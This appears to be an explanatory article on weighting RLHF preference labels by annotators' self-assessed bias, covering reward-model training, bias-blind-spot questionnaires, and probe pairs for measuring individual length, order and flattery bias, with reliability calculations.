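# Asking annotators how biased they are, and weighting their preference labels by the answers

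## What are preference labels, and why ask annotators about their own bias?

Developers of language models rely on people to judge the text that the models produce. Most often, a person called an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record is a preference label, and developers use large collections of these labels to train and compare models. Features that should not count also affect the choice. For example, an annotator may favour a response because it is longer or because it agrees with whoever wrote the prompt. One simple proposal for reducing the effect of these biases is to ask annotators how susceptible they are to them, and to give less weight to the labels of those who say they are more susceptible.

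No published study appears to have tested the whole proposal. The relevant evidence comes from psychology, crowdsourcing research and work on human feedback, each of which covers only part of the proposal.

### From a choice to a score

In *Lecture 18* of a Brandeis University course on annotation, Zhao (2026) gives students a typical item. The prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high-school student in two or three sentences. One response is a textbook definition with an example about studying instead of going to a concert, followed by a remark on the concept's place in economics. In the other, which is about half as long, opportunity cost is what you give up when you make a choice, such as whatever else the $15 you spent on lunch could have bought. The second response arguably suits a teenager better, but the first looks more thorough. Zhao then asks the students whether the first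 response's length drew them to it.

Real projects repeat this many thousands of times. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 such items from the chip maker NVIDIA, built with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and justified each choice in a sentence or two. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise choices and a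 ranking of nine contains 36, so rankings yield labels quickly.

The labels are then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of prompts and responses. Next, they use the preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to the first-stage model. In this last stage, developers use the reward model's scores in place of the annotators' judgement.

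Training a reward model requires an assumption about how a person's choice relates to the quality of the responses. The standard one is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

P is the probability that the annotator picks response A over response B. r(A) and r(B) are the quality of the two responses, and the function logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. β (beta) is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choices follow differences in quality. If A is better by one unit, an annotator picks it 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. With β = 0, the annotator picks each response half the time, regardless of quality.

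Developers typically treat β as one constant for all annotators and comparisons, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A single constant has no effect of its own, because doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues omit β from their training formula, which amounts to setting β = 1.

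For each label, that formula penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose the current scores put A half a unit above B, which implies a 62% chance that an annotator picks A. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is 0.47. If the annotator picked B, the penalty is 0.97, and training shifts the scores towards B more than it would have shifted them towards A. The calculation doesn't include the annotator's identity, so a label from someone easily swayed by length moves the scores exactly as much as the same label from someone who ignores length. The reward model therefore learns, as Zhao puts it, to predict what raters preferred, including their biases.

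### Noise and bias

A preference label can misrepresent the quality of the responses because of noise or bias. Noise is random error, as when an annotator misreads a line or is torn between two close options, and the mistake could as easily have gone the other way. Bias is systematic error caused by a feature that should not affect the judgment.

A small invented example shows why the difference matters. Response A is short and slightly better than the long response B, by 0.4 units, and β is 1. Annotators with no bias pick A about 60% of the time. Now suppose that length adds 0.8 units to the apparent quality of B. The apparent difference becomes −0.4, and annotators pick A only about 40% of the time. If a developer collects several labels on this pair and takes the majority, the chance that the majority favours the better response is:

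| Labels on the pair | Noise only | Noise and a shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Collecting more labels makes the majority label almost certain to be right when the only problem is noise, but just as certain to be wrong when annotators have the shared bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that rater errors average out as the dataset grows if they are independent across raters and centred on a stable preference, but errors that persistently lean one way remain, even when the raters never influence each other. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about stress and fatigue among raters and has no data, but this point is ordinary statistics and also applies to a bias toward long answers.

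The choice model above accounts for noise but not bias. However low β is, the model predicts that the annotator will pick the better response at least half the time, so it can't represent someone who picks the worse, longer response 60% of the time. Training can fit such labels only by raising the longer response's score, which makes the bias part of the reward model's measure of quality.

Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, does not reveal the problem either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult and the labelers erred independently, they would agree about this often whether each picked the better response 84% of the time or the worse one 84% of the time.

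There is some evidence that errors in real annotation data tend in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how inconsistently each annotator rated similar content, and found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random noise, we would expect the two halves to have roughly the same average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. However, these are ratings of single prompts, not choices between two responses, and a consistent annotator can be consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

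### The proposal

If extra labels cannot remove a bias, a developer might instead change whose labels count. Weighting by self-assessment does so in four steps:

1. Ask each annotator how susceptible he or she is to one or more named biases, for instance the tendency to prefer longer answers. The answer is a self-rating.
2. Turn the answers into a score for each annotator.
3. Convert the score into an annotator weight, which is lower for those who report more susceptibility.
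4. Use the weights when combining several labels on the same pair, or when training the reward model, so that a low-weight label moves the result less.

The scheme needs two things to be true. Annotators must differ in how biased they are, and they must know how they differ.

The invented example shows why both requirements matter. Suppose that half the annotators feel the pull of length and half do not. Together they pick the better response 50% of the time, so even unlimited labels would leave the pair undecided. If the self-ratings correctly identify the biased half and the developer gives them zero weight, the figure returns to 60%. The first requirement fails if everyone feels the same pull. The figure is then 40% under any weights, because there is nobody less biased to shift the weight to. The second fails if annotators differ but their self-ratings are unrelated to the difference.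 The two halves then receive the same weight on average and the figure stays at 50%, but the developer has thrown away part of the information in the labels. If the people who feel the pull most also deny it most firmly, weighting takes the figure below 50%.

The second requirement is met if annotators who rate themselves as more susceptible to bias generally are more susceptible than their colleagues, even if none of them knows the size of their own bias. Researchers can test this by checking whether self-ratings correlate, across annotators, with measured bias, which they estimate from choices on tasks built to reveal it.

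Asking annotators about their own bias is attractive mostly because it is quick. Each annotator spends a few minutes, once, on a handful of questions, and the answers are available before the first label. Other checks take more work. Zhao recommends mixing in test pairs with known answers, but experts must first agree on those answers, and many prompts, such as a request for a short story, have no correct one. Another option is to show people the same item twice and see whether they give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues favour such tests but concede that full coverage is expensive, and suggest repeating small subsets instead.

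Self-ratings also do not depend on what the other annotators think. Filters based on consensus, like the NVIDIA rule of keeping the three scores that agree most, work against isolated mistakes. But when most of the annotators on a pair share a bias, the filter removes the score of the person who resisted it. A question about bias could in principle identify that person, if they answer accurately.

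### A precedent, and current screening

At least one well-known preference pipeline has already used self-assessment. Ouyang and colleagues selected OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT on four criteria. Three tested performance: agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, agreement with them on rankings of responses, and the quality of the candidate's own replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. For the fourth, they asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive content in many areas, but for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked about the ability directly.

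This is a precedent for asking, but only a loose one for the proposal. The question concerns competence rather than bias, and a person may be very comfortable spotting slurs against a group and still prefer whichever answer is longer. The answers helped to decide who joined the team, but did not affect how much each label counted afterwards. They also carried less formal weight than the tests, since the researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% for the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the writing test, but none for the self-assessment. They made the final choice subjectively, and their account of the selection reports no check on whether the answers were accurate. For comparison, they also hired a second group from the same vendors without any screening, and these labelers agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones did, 77.3% against 72.6%. This is weak evidence about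 the screening's effect, because the screening aimed at sensitivity to harmful content, but it does show that unscreened annotators do not necessarily disagree more.

Some more recent disclosures don't describe how annotators were screened, and those that do report screening by credentials or track record. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics items, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual items. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), an academic study, opened its human evaluation to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a past approval rate of at least 95%. It paid them one cent per comparison and took the majority of three votes. At that rate, paying annotators to answer even a few minutes of questions about their bias would cost more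 than a large number of labels.

The large commercial developers publish less. Anthropic engages workers for "preference selection" through data work platforms, according to a passage from its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced on ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policy clauses. The passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions but not worker selection. An earlier card, for the Claude 4 models, lists data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the training sources, as Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including their instructions to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the least disclosed topics. None of these published descriptions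 includes a question to annotators about their own biases, though a company could be asking one without saying so.

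## How is self-assessed susceptibility asked about and scored?

Psychologists have questionnaires for self-assessed bias, though they did not write them for annotators. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) contains the best-documented one, which has 14 items that each describe one bias in a few sentences. The item on the halo effect, for instance, describes how some people rate attractive people as nicer, more interesting or more able than they deserve. Other items cover following the crowd, avoiding bad news, and taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances.

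After each description, the respondent gives two ratings from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). One is a self-rating, for how far he or she shows the tendency. The other is for how far the average American shows it. The researchers subtract the self-rating from the rating of the average American on each item and average the 14 differences:

blind spot score = average of (rating of the average American − self-rating)

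Someone who answers 3 for themselves and 5 for the average American on every item scores 2. Scores range from −6 to 6, and a positive score means the person claims to be less biased than the average American.

Most people claim to be less biased than their peers. Across five samples totaling 661 people, Scopelliti and colleagues found a mean score of 1.48. About 85% of respondents scored above zero by a margin that was at least marginally significant, and only one scored significantly below zero. Psychologists call this pattern the bias blind spot, since most people cannot all be right about being less biased than their peers.

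### Where the method comes from

The paired ratings go back to *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), in which Pronin, Lin and Ross had 24 Stanford students rate themselves and the average American on eight biases. After each description, the students answered "To what extent do you believe that you show this effect or tendency?" and the matching question about the average American. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American, on a scale from 1 to 9.

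Students at a selective university might be right to think they reason better than the average American, so in a second survey Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but did not disappear. The students' ratings averaged 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for the average classmate.

These surveys were about people in general, so a gap between two averages was enough to make the point. Weighting annotators requires a score that reliably distinguishes one person from another, and Scopelliti and colleagues set out to build one.

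### How reliable the scale is

The first version of the scale had 27 items, some copied from the 2002 surveys and some new. A sample of 172 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered them. Dropping items that repeated a bias already covered, and items that correlated less than 0.40 with the rest of the scale, left 14.

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of whether people who score high on one item of a questionnaire also tend to score high on the others, with 1 being perfect consistency. The 14 items had an alpha of 0.86. Alpha was only slightly lower in the five later samples, between 0.82 and 0.85, even though the researchers had picked items that correlated well in the first sample, which could have inflated its alpha.

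The alpha is high in large part because the scale has 14 items. Pairs of items correlated only 0.30 on average, but differences specific to single items tend to cancel out in the total. A developer who asks about only three biases would get a less consistent total. With the same average correlation, the standard formula gives an alpha of about 0.56 for three items and 0.30 for one.

Scopelliti and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits that could explain the pattern of answers. They found one, which accounted for 35% of the variation. People who claim to be less biased than others about attractive strangers tend to claim the same about bad news or political candidates. This justifies averaging the items into one score, but it is a drawback for weighting. A developer wants to know which annotators are swayed by response length in particular,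 and the answers partly reflect a general habit of rating oneself as less biased than other people, or equally biased.

Eight days later, 83 of the original respondents completed the 14 items again. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, so people who claimed an unusually large advantage over the average American the first time mostly did so again.

None of these figures shows that the answers are true. An annotator who is sure that length never sways her will give herself a low rating this week and next week, whether or not she is right. If she is equally sure about every bias, her answers will also be consistent across items. Reliability does limit how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. By a standard result in test theory, the maximum correlation is 0.89 for a score with a reliability of 0.80 and 0.75 for one with a reliability of 0.56. But even a perfectly reliable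 score can be unrelated to measured bias.

An annotator's self-assessment could also be a poor guide to her bias if the bias changes over time and her answer does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the conditions of annotation can change how the same rater labels, so that part of the distortion comes from variation within raters rather than differences between them. If they are right, an annotator could describe herself accurately on the day she joins and still be much more biased at the end of a long shift.

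### Two scores that can disagree

The same answers yield two possible scores, the average self-rating and the blind spot score. Suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, have rated themselves and the average annotator on several biases, with these averages:

| | Self-rating | Rating of the average annotator | Blind spot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Ana rates herself as more biased than Ben rates himself. But she thinks she is less biased than her colleagues, while Ben thinks he is no less biased than his, so Ben makes the humbler claim about how he compares with other people.

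There is a second ambiguity, which concerns what an admission of bias means. A developer could treat Ana's self-rating of 5 as a warning, on the grounds that people who report more bias have more. Or the developer could count it in her favour, because someone who knows that long answers tempt her can look twice before choosing one, whereas someone who has never noticed the temptation can't. Depending on the score and the reading, the annotator who loses weight is:

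| | Using self-ratings | Using blind spot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting bias means having more of it | Ana | Ben |
| Admitting bias means being more aware of it | Ben | Ana |

If self-ratings and blind spot scores are roughly normally distributed, the choice between them would matter for about 27% of pairs of people, those who look like Ana and Ben. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) gave each of 653 Canadian and American adults half of the 14 items. Its means, standard deviations and test statistic imply that the two scores correlated at about −0.66. In most pairs, then, the person who admits to more bias also has the lower blind spot score, and the two scores pick out the same person under either reading.

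Some people use high numbers for everything, and blind spot scores remove much of that effect by subtracting one rating from another. But the scores also depend on what respondents believe about other people, which has no obvious connection to the quality of their labels.

The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others also depends on who the others are. Mandel and colleagues asked about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American and found a mean gap of 0.53, about a third of the 1.48 that Scopelliti and colleagues reported. The two teams recruited differently, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. For annotation, the natural comparison is the average annotator on the same project, but a new recruit may never have met another annotator there. In a second experiment, Mandel and colleagues addressed a similar problem by telling respondents who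 else was taking the survey, including their age range and first language.

The choice between the two readings affects far more people than the choice of score. The weighting proposal takes the answers at face value, while research on the bias blind spot mostly favours the opposite reading. Scopelliti and colleagues call the blind spot a "metabias", a bias in recognising other biases, so on their view a high blind-spot score suggests that a person is worse at recognising bias. Before collecting data, they also considered that people who claim to be less biased might be right, or that the claim might be unrelated to how well they make decisions.

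One of their experiments gives some support to both sides. Among people who had read an unrelated article, those with higher blind spot scores were somewhat less prone to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. An article warning about this error helped high scorers less than low scorers, perhaps because they saw no need to correct themselves or had less to correct.

Which reading is right decides whether a high self-rating should lower an annotator's weight or raise it, and the questionnaire alone can't settle that.

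### Other ways to ask

A single comparative rating can replace the paired ratings. In a third survey, Pronin and colleagues asked 76 travellers at San Francisco International Airport to compare their own susceptibility with that of the average traveller there that day, on a scale from 1 (much less susceptible) through 5 (the same) to 9 (much more). However, this format doesn't show how biased people think they are. A 3 could come from someone who thinks he is hardly biased, or from someone who thinks he is quite biased and everyone else is worse.

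A developer could also ask about character instead of specific biases. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against their peers on six traits, including objectivity, dependability and selfishness. Such questions are quick, but the answer to "How objective are you?" doesn't show whether an annotator is swayed by length, order or flattery. Self-ratings can also be too favorable. Overall, 79 of the 91 students rated themselves better than average.

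Those students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves as better than average, and predicted how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79 students, 24% expected to score less favourably than they had rated themselves, 63% the same and 13% more favourably. At most about half the students could have been better than average, so many of these predictions must have been wrong.

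Asking annotators to predict a result could be more useful if the result were specific. For example, a developer might ask, "Imagine 20 pairs of equally good responses, in which one response is always much longer. How many times would you choose the longer one?" An annotator with no length bias would choose it about 10 times. The developer could then show the annotator 20 such pairs and compare the count with the prediction. A rating of 4 out of 7 can't be checked this way, because nobody has defined how much bias a 4 stands for. But once the developer has run the test, the prediction is largely redundant.

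Another option is to ask after each label whether length influenced the choice, as Zhao did with the opportunity-cost item. This differs from asking how confident annotators are in a label, since they can be confident in a choice they made because of length. An advantage is that the question is about a specific, recent choice, and the answers can change during a shift. But annotators have to answer thousands of extra questions.

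The closest experiment is the last study by Pronin and colleagues. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score, and both students then rated how valid the test was. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than the other student did. The researchers described this self-serving tendency to the students and asked how much their own score had influenced their rating, and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's rating. On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers from students in those 15 pairs averaged 3.57 for themselves and 4.30 for their partners.

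So these students acknowledged some influence on themselves, though they saw more of it in their partners. The study is small, and it does not show whether the students who admitted more influence had actually been influenced more, which a developer would need to know.

### What the questions might look like for annotators

Length and flattery are particularly worth asking about. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a search for biased labels in Anthropic-HH, a public set of preference labels from Anthropic. The researchers used a statistical method to flag labels that seemed to reflect a preference for length or sycophancy, and annotators judged the pairs again without seeing the original labels. The researchers concluded that both biases are "not uncommon" in real data. However, some of the annotators were the researchers themselves, and because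 only flagged labels were rechecked, the results can't show how common either bias is overall.

The following items adapt the format of the 14-item scale. They are illustrations only, and nobody has tested them.

- Length: "Some annotators tend to choose the longer of two responses even when the extra text adds nothing useful. For example, they may choose a four-paragraph answer over a one-paragraph answer that makes the same points."
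- Order: "Some annotators tend to choose the response that they read first. If they had seen the same two responses in the opposite order, they would sometimes have chosen the other one."
- Flattery: "Some annotators tend to choose a response that praises the person who wrote the prompt. For example, when someone asks for feedback on a poem, they may choose a response that compliments the poem over one that gives better advice."

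After each description, annotators would rate from 1 to 7 how much they show the tendency themselves and how much the average annotator on the project shows it.

The items generally avoid the word "bias" because calling something a bias implies that it is bad. Pronin and colleagues wrote "effect" or "tendency" instead. Scopelliti and colleagues also tried to avoid words such as "bias" and "error", but one of their items mentions "irrational decisions" and another mentions "gender biases".

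For the airport survey, Pronin and colleagues had six psychology students judge how badly each of 16 biases reflects on a person. Travellers claimed to be less susceptible than others to the eight worst-looking biases, by 0.61 points on average, but not to the other eight. The worst-looking biases also tended to be the hardest to notice in oneself, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. Still, annotators may well find it easier to admit that they like long answers than that they fall for flattery, in which case a 3 on one item does not mean the same as a 3 on the other.

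The wording "some annotators" is also deliberate. In their first survey, Pronin and colleagues began the descriptions with "Psychologists have claimed that people". They later changed this to "some people" because the original wording led respondents to rate their peers as highly susceptible. Mandel and colleagues argue that descriptions of this kind still account for part of the gap between self-ratings and ratings of others.

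Technical language causes a different problem, because respondents who misunderstand a term will rate some other tendency. One item in the 14-item scale, for example, refers to "overly dispositional inferences". In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues asked people whether they had understood the descriptions, but anyone who misread an item without realizing it would still say yes. Annotators could likewise misunderstand "sycophancy" or "position bias", so an example is safer than the term.

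People may also understand a description and see nothing wrong with the behaviour. The first item in the scale describes judging a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, which many people would defend as a moral principle. Likewise, an annotator might always choose longer responses because she believes they contain more information, and she is often right. The draft item therefore specifies that the extra text "adds nothing useful", but an annotator who is misled by padding thinks it is useful, so she can honestly answer 1.

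Another flaw in the draft length item is that it covers bias in only one direction. Someone who rejects good answers because they are long would also truthfully answer 1 and keep full weight. A scale from "I favour shorter responses" to "I favour longer responses", with "neither" in the middle, would fix this. The order item needs the same change to cover annotators who favour the response they read last, but answers to it may be guesses on any scale. Annotators can notice that they keep choosing long responses, but they normally see each pair in only one order, so they can't know what they would have chosen in the other.

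## How can an annotator's actual bias be measured?

To check a self-rating's accuracy, a developer must compare it with how strongly the feature in question sways that annotator's choices. Researchers have documented several biases in human judgements of model responses, but most of their studies describe the average rater. Measuring one person's bias takes a different kind of test and many more judgements per person.

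### Biases in the average rater

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed that confident language can hide errors. They had language models answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses than for cautious ones.

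Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. These ratings correlated 0.68 with how assertive the response sounded and 0.53 with how complex its language was. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which causes which, since people may also perceive a good response as more assertive.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For length, list formatting, jargon and flattery, workers on the recruitment site Prolific judged 100 pairs per feature, with three workers judging each pair. The majority preferred the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, the one with more jargon in 20.9%, and the more flattering one in about 50%. Reward models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

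The same researchers examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, where the two responses can differ in many ways at once. When only one response was structured as a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. Among pairs that differed in length, the labels favoured the longer response about 46% of the time.

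These results count against the common assumption that raters generally like long answers, but they reveal little about individual raters. Suppose a group picks the longer response 34% of the time. Everyone in it might do so at about that rate, or one rater in five might pick it 80% of the time and the rest 22%. A 50% split on flattery could mean that flattery affects nobody's choices, or that half the raters favor it and the other half dislike it. Weighting could help only in the second case. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each worker at most three judgements per feature, far too few to tell the cases apart.

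### Why group comparisons give no individual score

Many bias experiments show each person only one version of a task. A developer could study length this way by showing half the annotators a short answer and the other half a padded version of it. If the padded version averages 7.2 out of 10 and the short one averages 6.8, length has probably raised the ratings by about 0.4 points. But the developer can't tell how much length swayed an annotator who gave the padded version an 8, because she never rated the short one. She may be a generous marker, or she may have liked the answer for good reasons.

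*Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a general obstacle in psychology, where researchers typically test hindsight bias and status quo bias by comparing groups. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) reports a crowdsourcing study of this kind, run to test whether rating a text on five criteria at once makes the ratings influence one another. The study collected ratings both one criterion at a time and all together. Of the 549 workers who rated restaurant reviews, only 19 rated every review on every criterion in both ways.

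One remedy is to give everyone both versions, but people who recognise a question tend to repeat their answer. Aczel and colleagues report that biases often look much weaker when the same person sees both, and that some researchers leave a week between the two versions.

### Building probe pairs

Preference labelling can avoid this problem because annotators already compare two responses side by side. A probe pair consists of two responses of equal quality that differ only in the feature being tested, so an unbiased annotator should choose each about half the time. Ordinary pairs can't be used to measure a bias towards length, for example, because longer responses are often better and an annotator who usually picks them may be right.

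Equal quality is hard to achieve. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate each feature by rewriting every response twice. For length, GPT-4o first made the response longer and then made that version shorter again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so that both would have any accidental effects of rewriting. Even so, padding can make a response worse. In one of their examples, exercise that "strengthens muscles" becomes exercise that produces "muscular fortification through resistance training". A rater who rejects the second version shows good judgement, and that may explain much of the 33.7% figure.

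Another approach is to start with pairs that people have already called ties. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that evaluate speech, tested for length bias by selecting tied pairs whose responses differed in length. However, the people who declared the ties may have had the bias themselves. If they favoured longer responses, some of the longer responses in these pairs were slightly worse, and an unbiased annotator would appear to favour short ones.

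Such flaws matter less when the aim is to compare annotators. If the longer responses in a test are all slightly worse than they should be, every annotator's score drops by a roughly similar amount and their ranking mostly stays the same. A correlation with self-ratings depends on how annotators differ, so the test can still be useful even if a score of zero doesn't mean an annotator is unbiased.

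Some annotators will choose at random, and they look unbiased if they are tested only on probe pairs. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests language models used as judges, combines two kinds of pair that would identify them. In the first, the longer response adds only padding. In the second, the shorter response is a truncated copy of the longer one, so the longer one is better. A judge that chooses only by length picks the longer response both times, while a careful judge picks it only in the second kind. A judge that chooses at random gets about half the truncated pairs wrong. Llama leaned towards padding, with a score of +0.44 where 0 means no preference, and chose the complete response in 88% of the truncated pairs. Claude leaned slightly against padding, at −0.12, and chose the complete response in 96%. Combining the two kinds of pair should work for human annotators too.

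Finally, annotators may notice that they are being tested. Two responses that make the same points at different lengths look odd, and an annotator who guesses the purpose can avoid choosing the longer one. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. This could be why their raters rejected jargon so often in the constructed pairs while the labels in the training data slightly favoured it. Mixing probe pairs into normal work would make them harder to spot, but the measured bias may still be lower than the annotator's everyday bias.

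### From choices to a measured bias

The standard choice model has no place for an annotator's bias, but adding one term is enough to include it:

P(annotator a prefers A to B) = logistic(β_a × (r(A) − r(B)) + γ_a × (f(A) − f(B)))

Here β_a (beta) is the annotator's own rationality parameter and r is quality, as before. The function f records the feature under test. For length, f is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one. γ_a (gamma) is the annotator's measured bias. It is zero if length does not affect the annotator's choices, positive if they favor longer responses, and negative if they favor shorter ones.

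In a probe pair the two responses have equal quality, so the first term disappears and the annotator picks the longer response with probability logistic(γ_a). The developer can reverse this to estimate γ_a from the choices. Suppose an annotator picks the longer response in 28 of 40 probe pairs, or 70%. Then

γ_a = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The harm this bias does also depends on β_a. If two annotators both have a γ of 0.85 and the shorter response in a pair is better by half a unit, the annotator with a β of 1 picks the better response 41% of the time, while the one with a β of 3, whose choices depend more on quality, picks it 66% of the time.

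Estimating β_a requires pairs with a known difference in quality, and such pairs are also hard to make. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. Their individual choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. In the other third of cases, the lawyers may have been mistaken, or the documents may not have turned out as intended.

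Including pairs of unequal quality also helps identify annotators who use length only to break ties. Such an annotator might pick the longer response in all 40 probe pairs, yet never choose a worse response because it was longer. The formula can't represent this behavior because it adds the same amount for length however large the difference in quality. A developer who relied on probe pairs alone would mistake a harmless habit for an extreme bias. In *AudioJudge*, the preference for longer responses mainly affected comparisons between responses of similar quality, and ties made up only about 20% of the data.

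The measured bias can also depend on whether annotators are allowed to answer "tie". Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't show how often a rater sees no difference. An annotator who picks A 60% of the time might have a definite opinion every time, or she might see no difference in 80% of pairs, choose at random on those, and prefer A in the other 20%. On probe pairs, an annotator with a mild bias may answer "tie" whenever that option is available, and reveal the bias only when it isn't. It makes sense for the probe pairs to use the same format as the real labelling task, because the developer wants to correct the labels from that task.

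### Measuring order bias

A bias towards the first or second response is easier to isolate, because the developer can reverse the order without changing either text. Zhang and colleagues show that both orders are necessary, because if A always comes first, a preference for A can't be distinguished from a preference for the first response.

Let f be +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, and use this value in place of the feature difference. The log-odds of choosing A, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, are then:

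- A first: β_a × (r(A) − r(B)) + γ_a
- A second: β_a × (r(A) − r(B)) − γ_a

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the quality term and leaves 2γ_a. If an annotator would choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and γ_a is half the difference, or 0.49. On a pair of equal quality, she would choose the first response 62% of the time.

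In practice, nobody judges one pair often enough to produce such percentages. A developer would show each annotator many different pairs in random order and estimate γ_a from all of them. This also avoids repeated pairs, which annotators may remember.

Counting how often an annotator's verdict changes after a swap is simpler, but it mixes bias with noise. Someone who flips a coin each time changes her verdict half the time but has no order bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in model responses, reports how often the verdicts of eight language models changed and separately estimates which direction each model leaned. Only GPT-5.4 had no clear lean in either of the two test conditions. Zhang and colleagues also estimate order bias only for language models, so neither paper shows how large it is in people.

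### How precise is the measurement?

The annotator with 28 longer choices out of 40 has an estimated γ of 0.85, but 40 choices leave a lot of room for luck. The standard error is

1 / √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.345

This gives a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 1.52, so her long-run rate of choosing the longer response could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 82%.

Whether that is precise enough depends on how much annotators differ. Suppose their true values of γ have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average annotator picks the longer response 70% of the time, about two-thirds of annotators would then pick it between 63% and 76% of the time. The reliability of the test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from these real differences:

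reliability = 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.345²) = 0.43

More than half the variation in the scores would be luck. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Standard deviation of true γ | 20 pairs | 40 pairs | 100 pairs | 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

None of the studies of human raters described above reports this standard deviation for length, flattery or any other feature. A developer would have to estimate it from a pilot, which could easily show that a short test is useless.

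The group's average bias is much easier to measure than an individual's. If 100 annotators each judge 40 pairs, and γ has a standard deviation of 0.3 across annotators, the average γ has a standard error of about 0.05. The same data can therefore show clearly that annotators favour long responses on average without reliably identifying which annotators favour them most.

An unreliable test limits correlations just as an unreliable questionnaire does. Statisticians call this attenuation:

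observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of the test)

If annotators knew their own length bias perfectly, and their self-ratings were as reliable as the 14-item questionnaire (0.80), the ratings' correlation with a 40-pair test (reliability 0.43) would still be only √(0.80 × 0.43), or about 0.59. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 85 people if the correlation is 0.30 and about 250 if it is 0.18.

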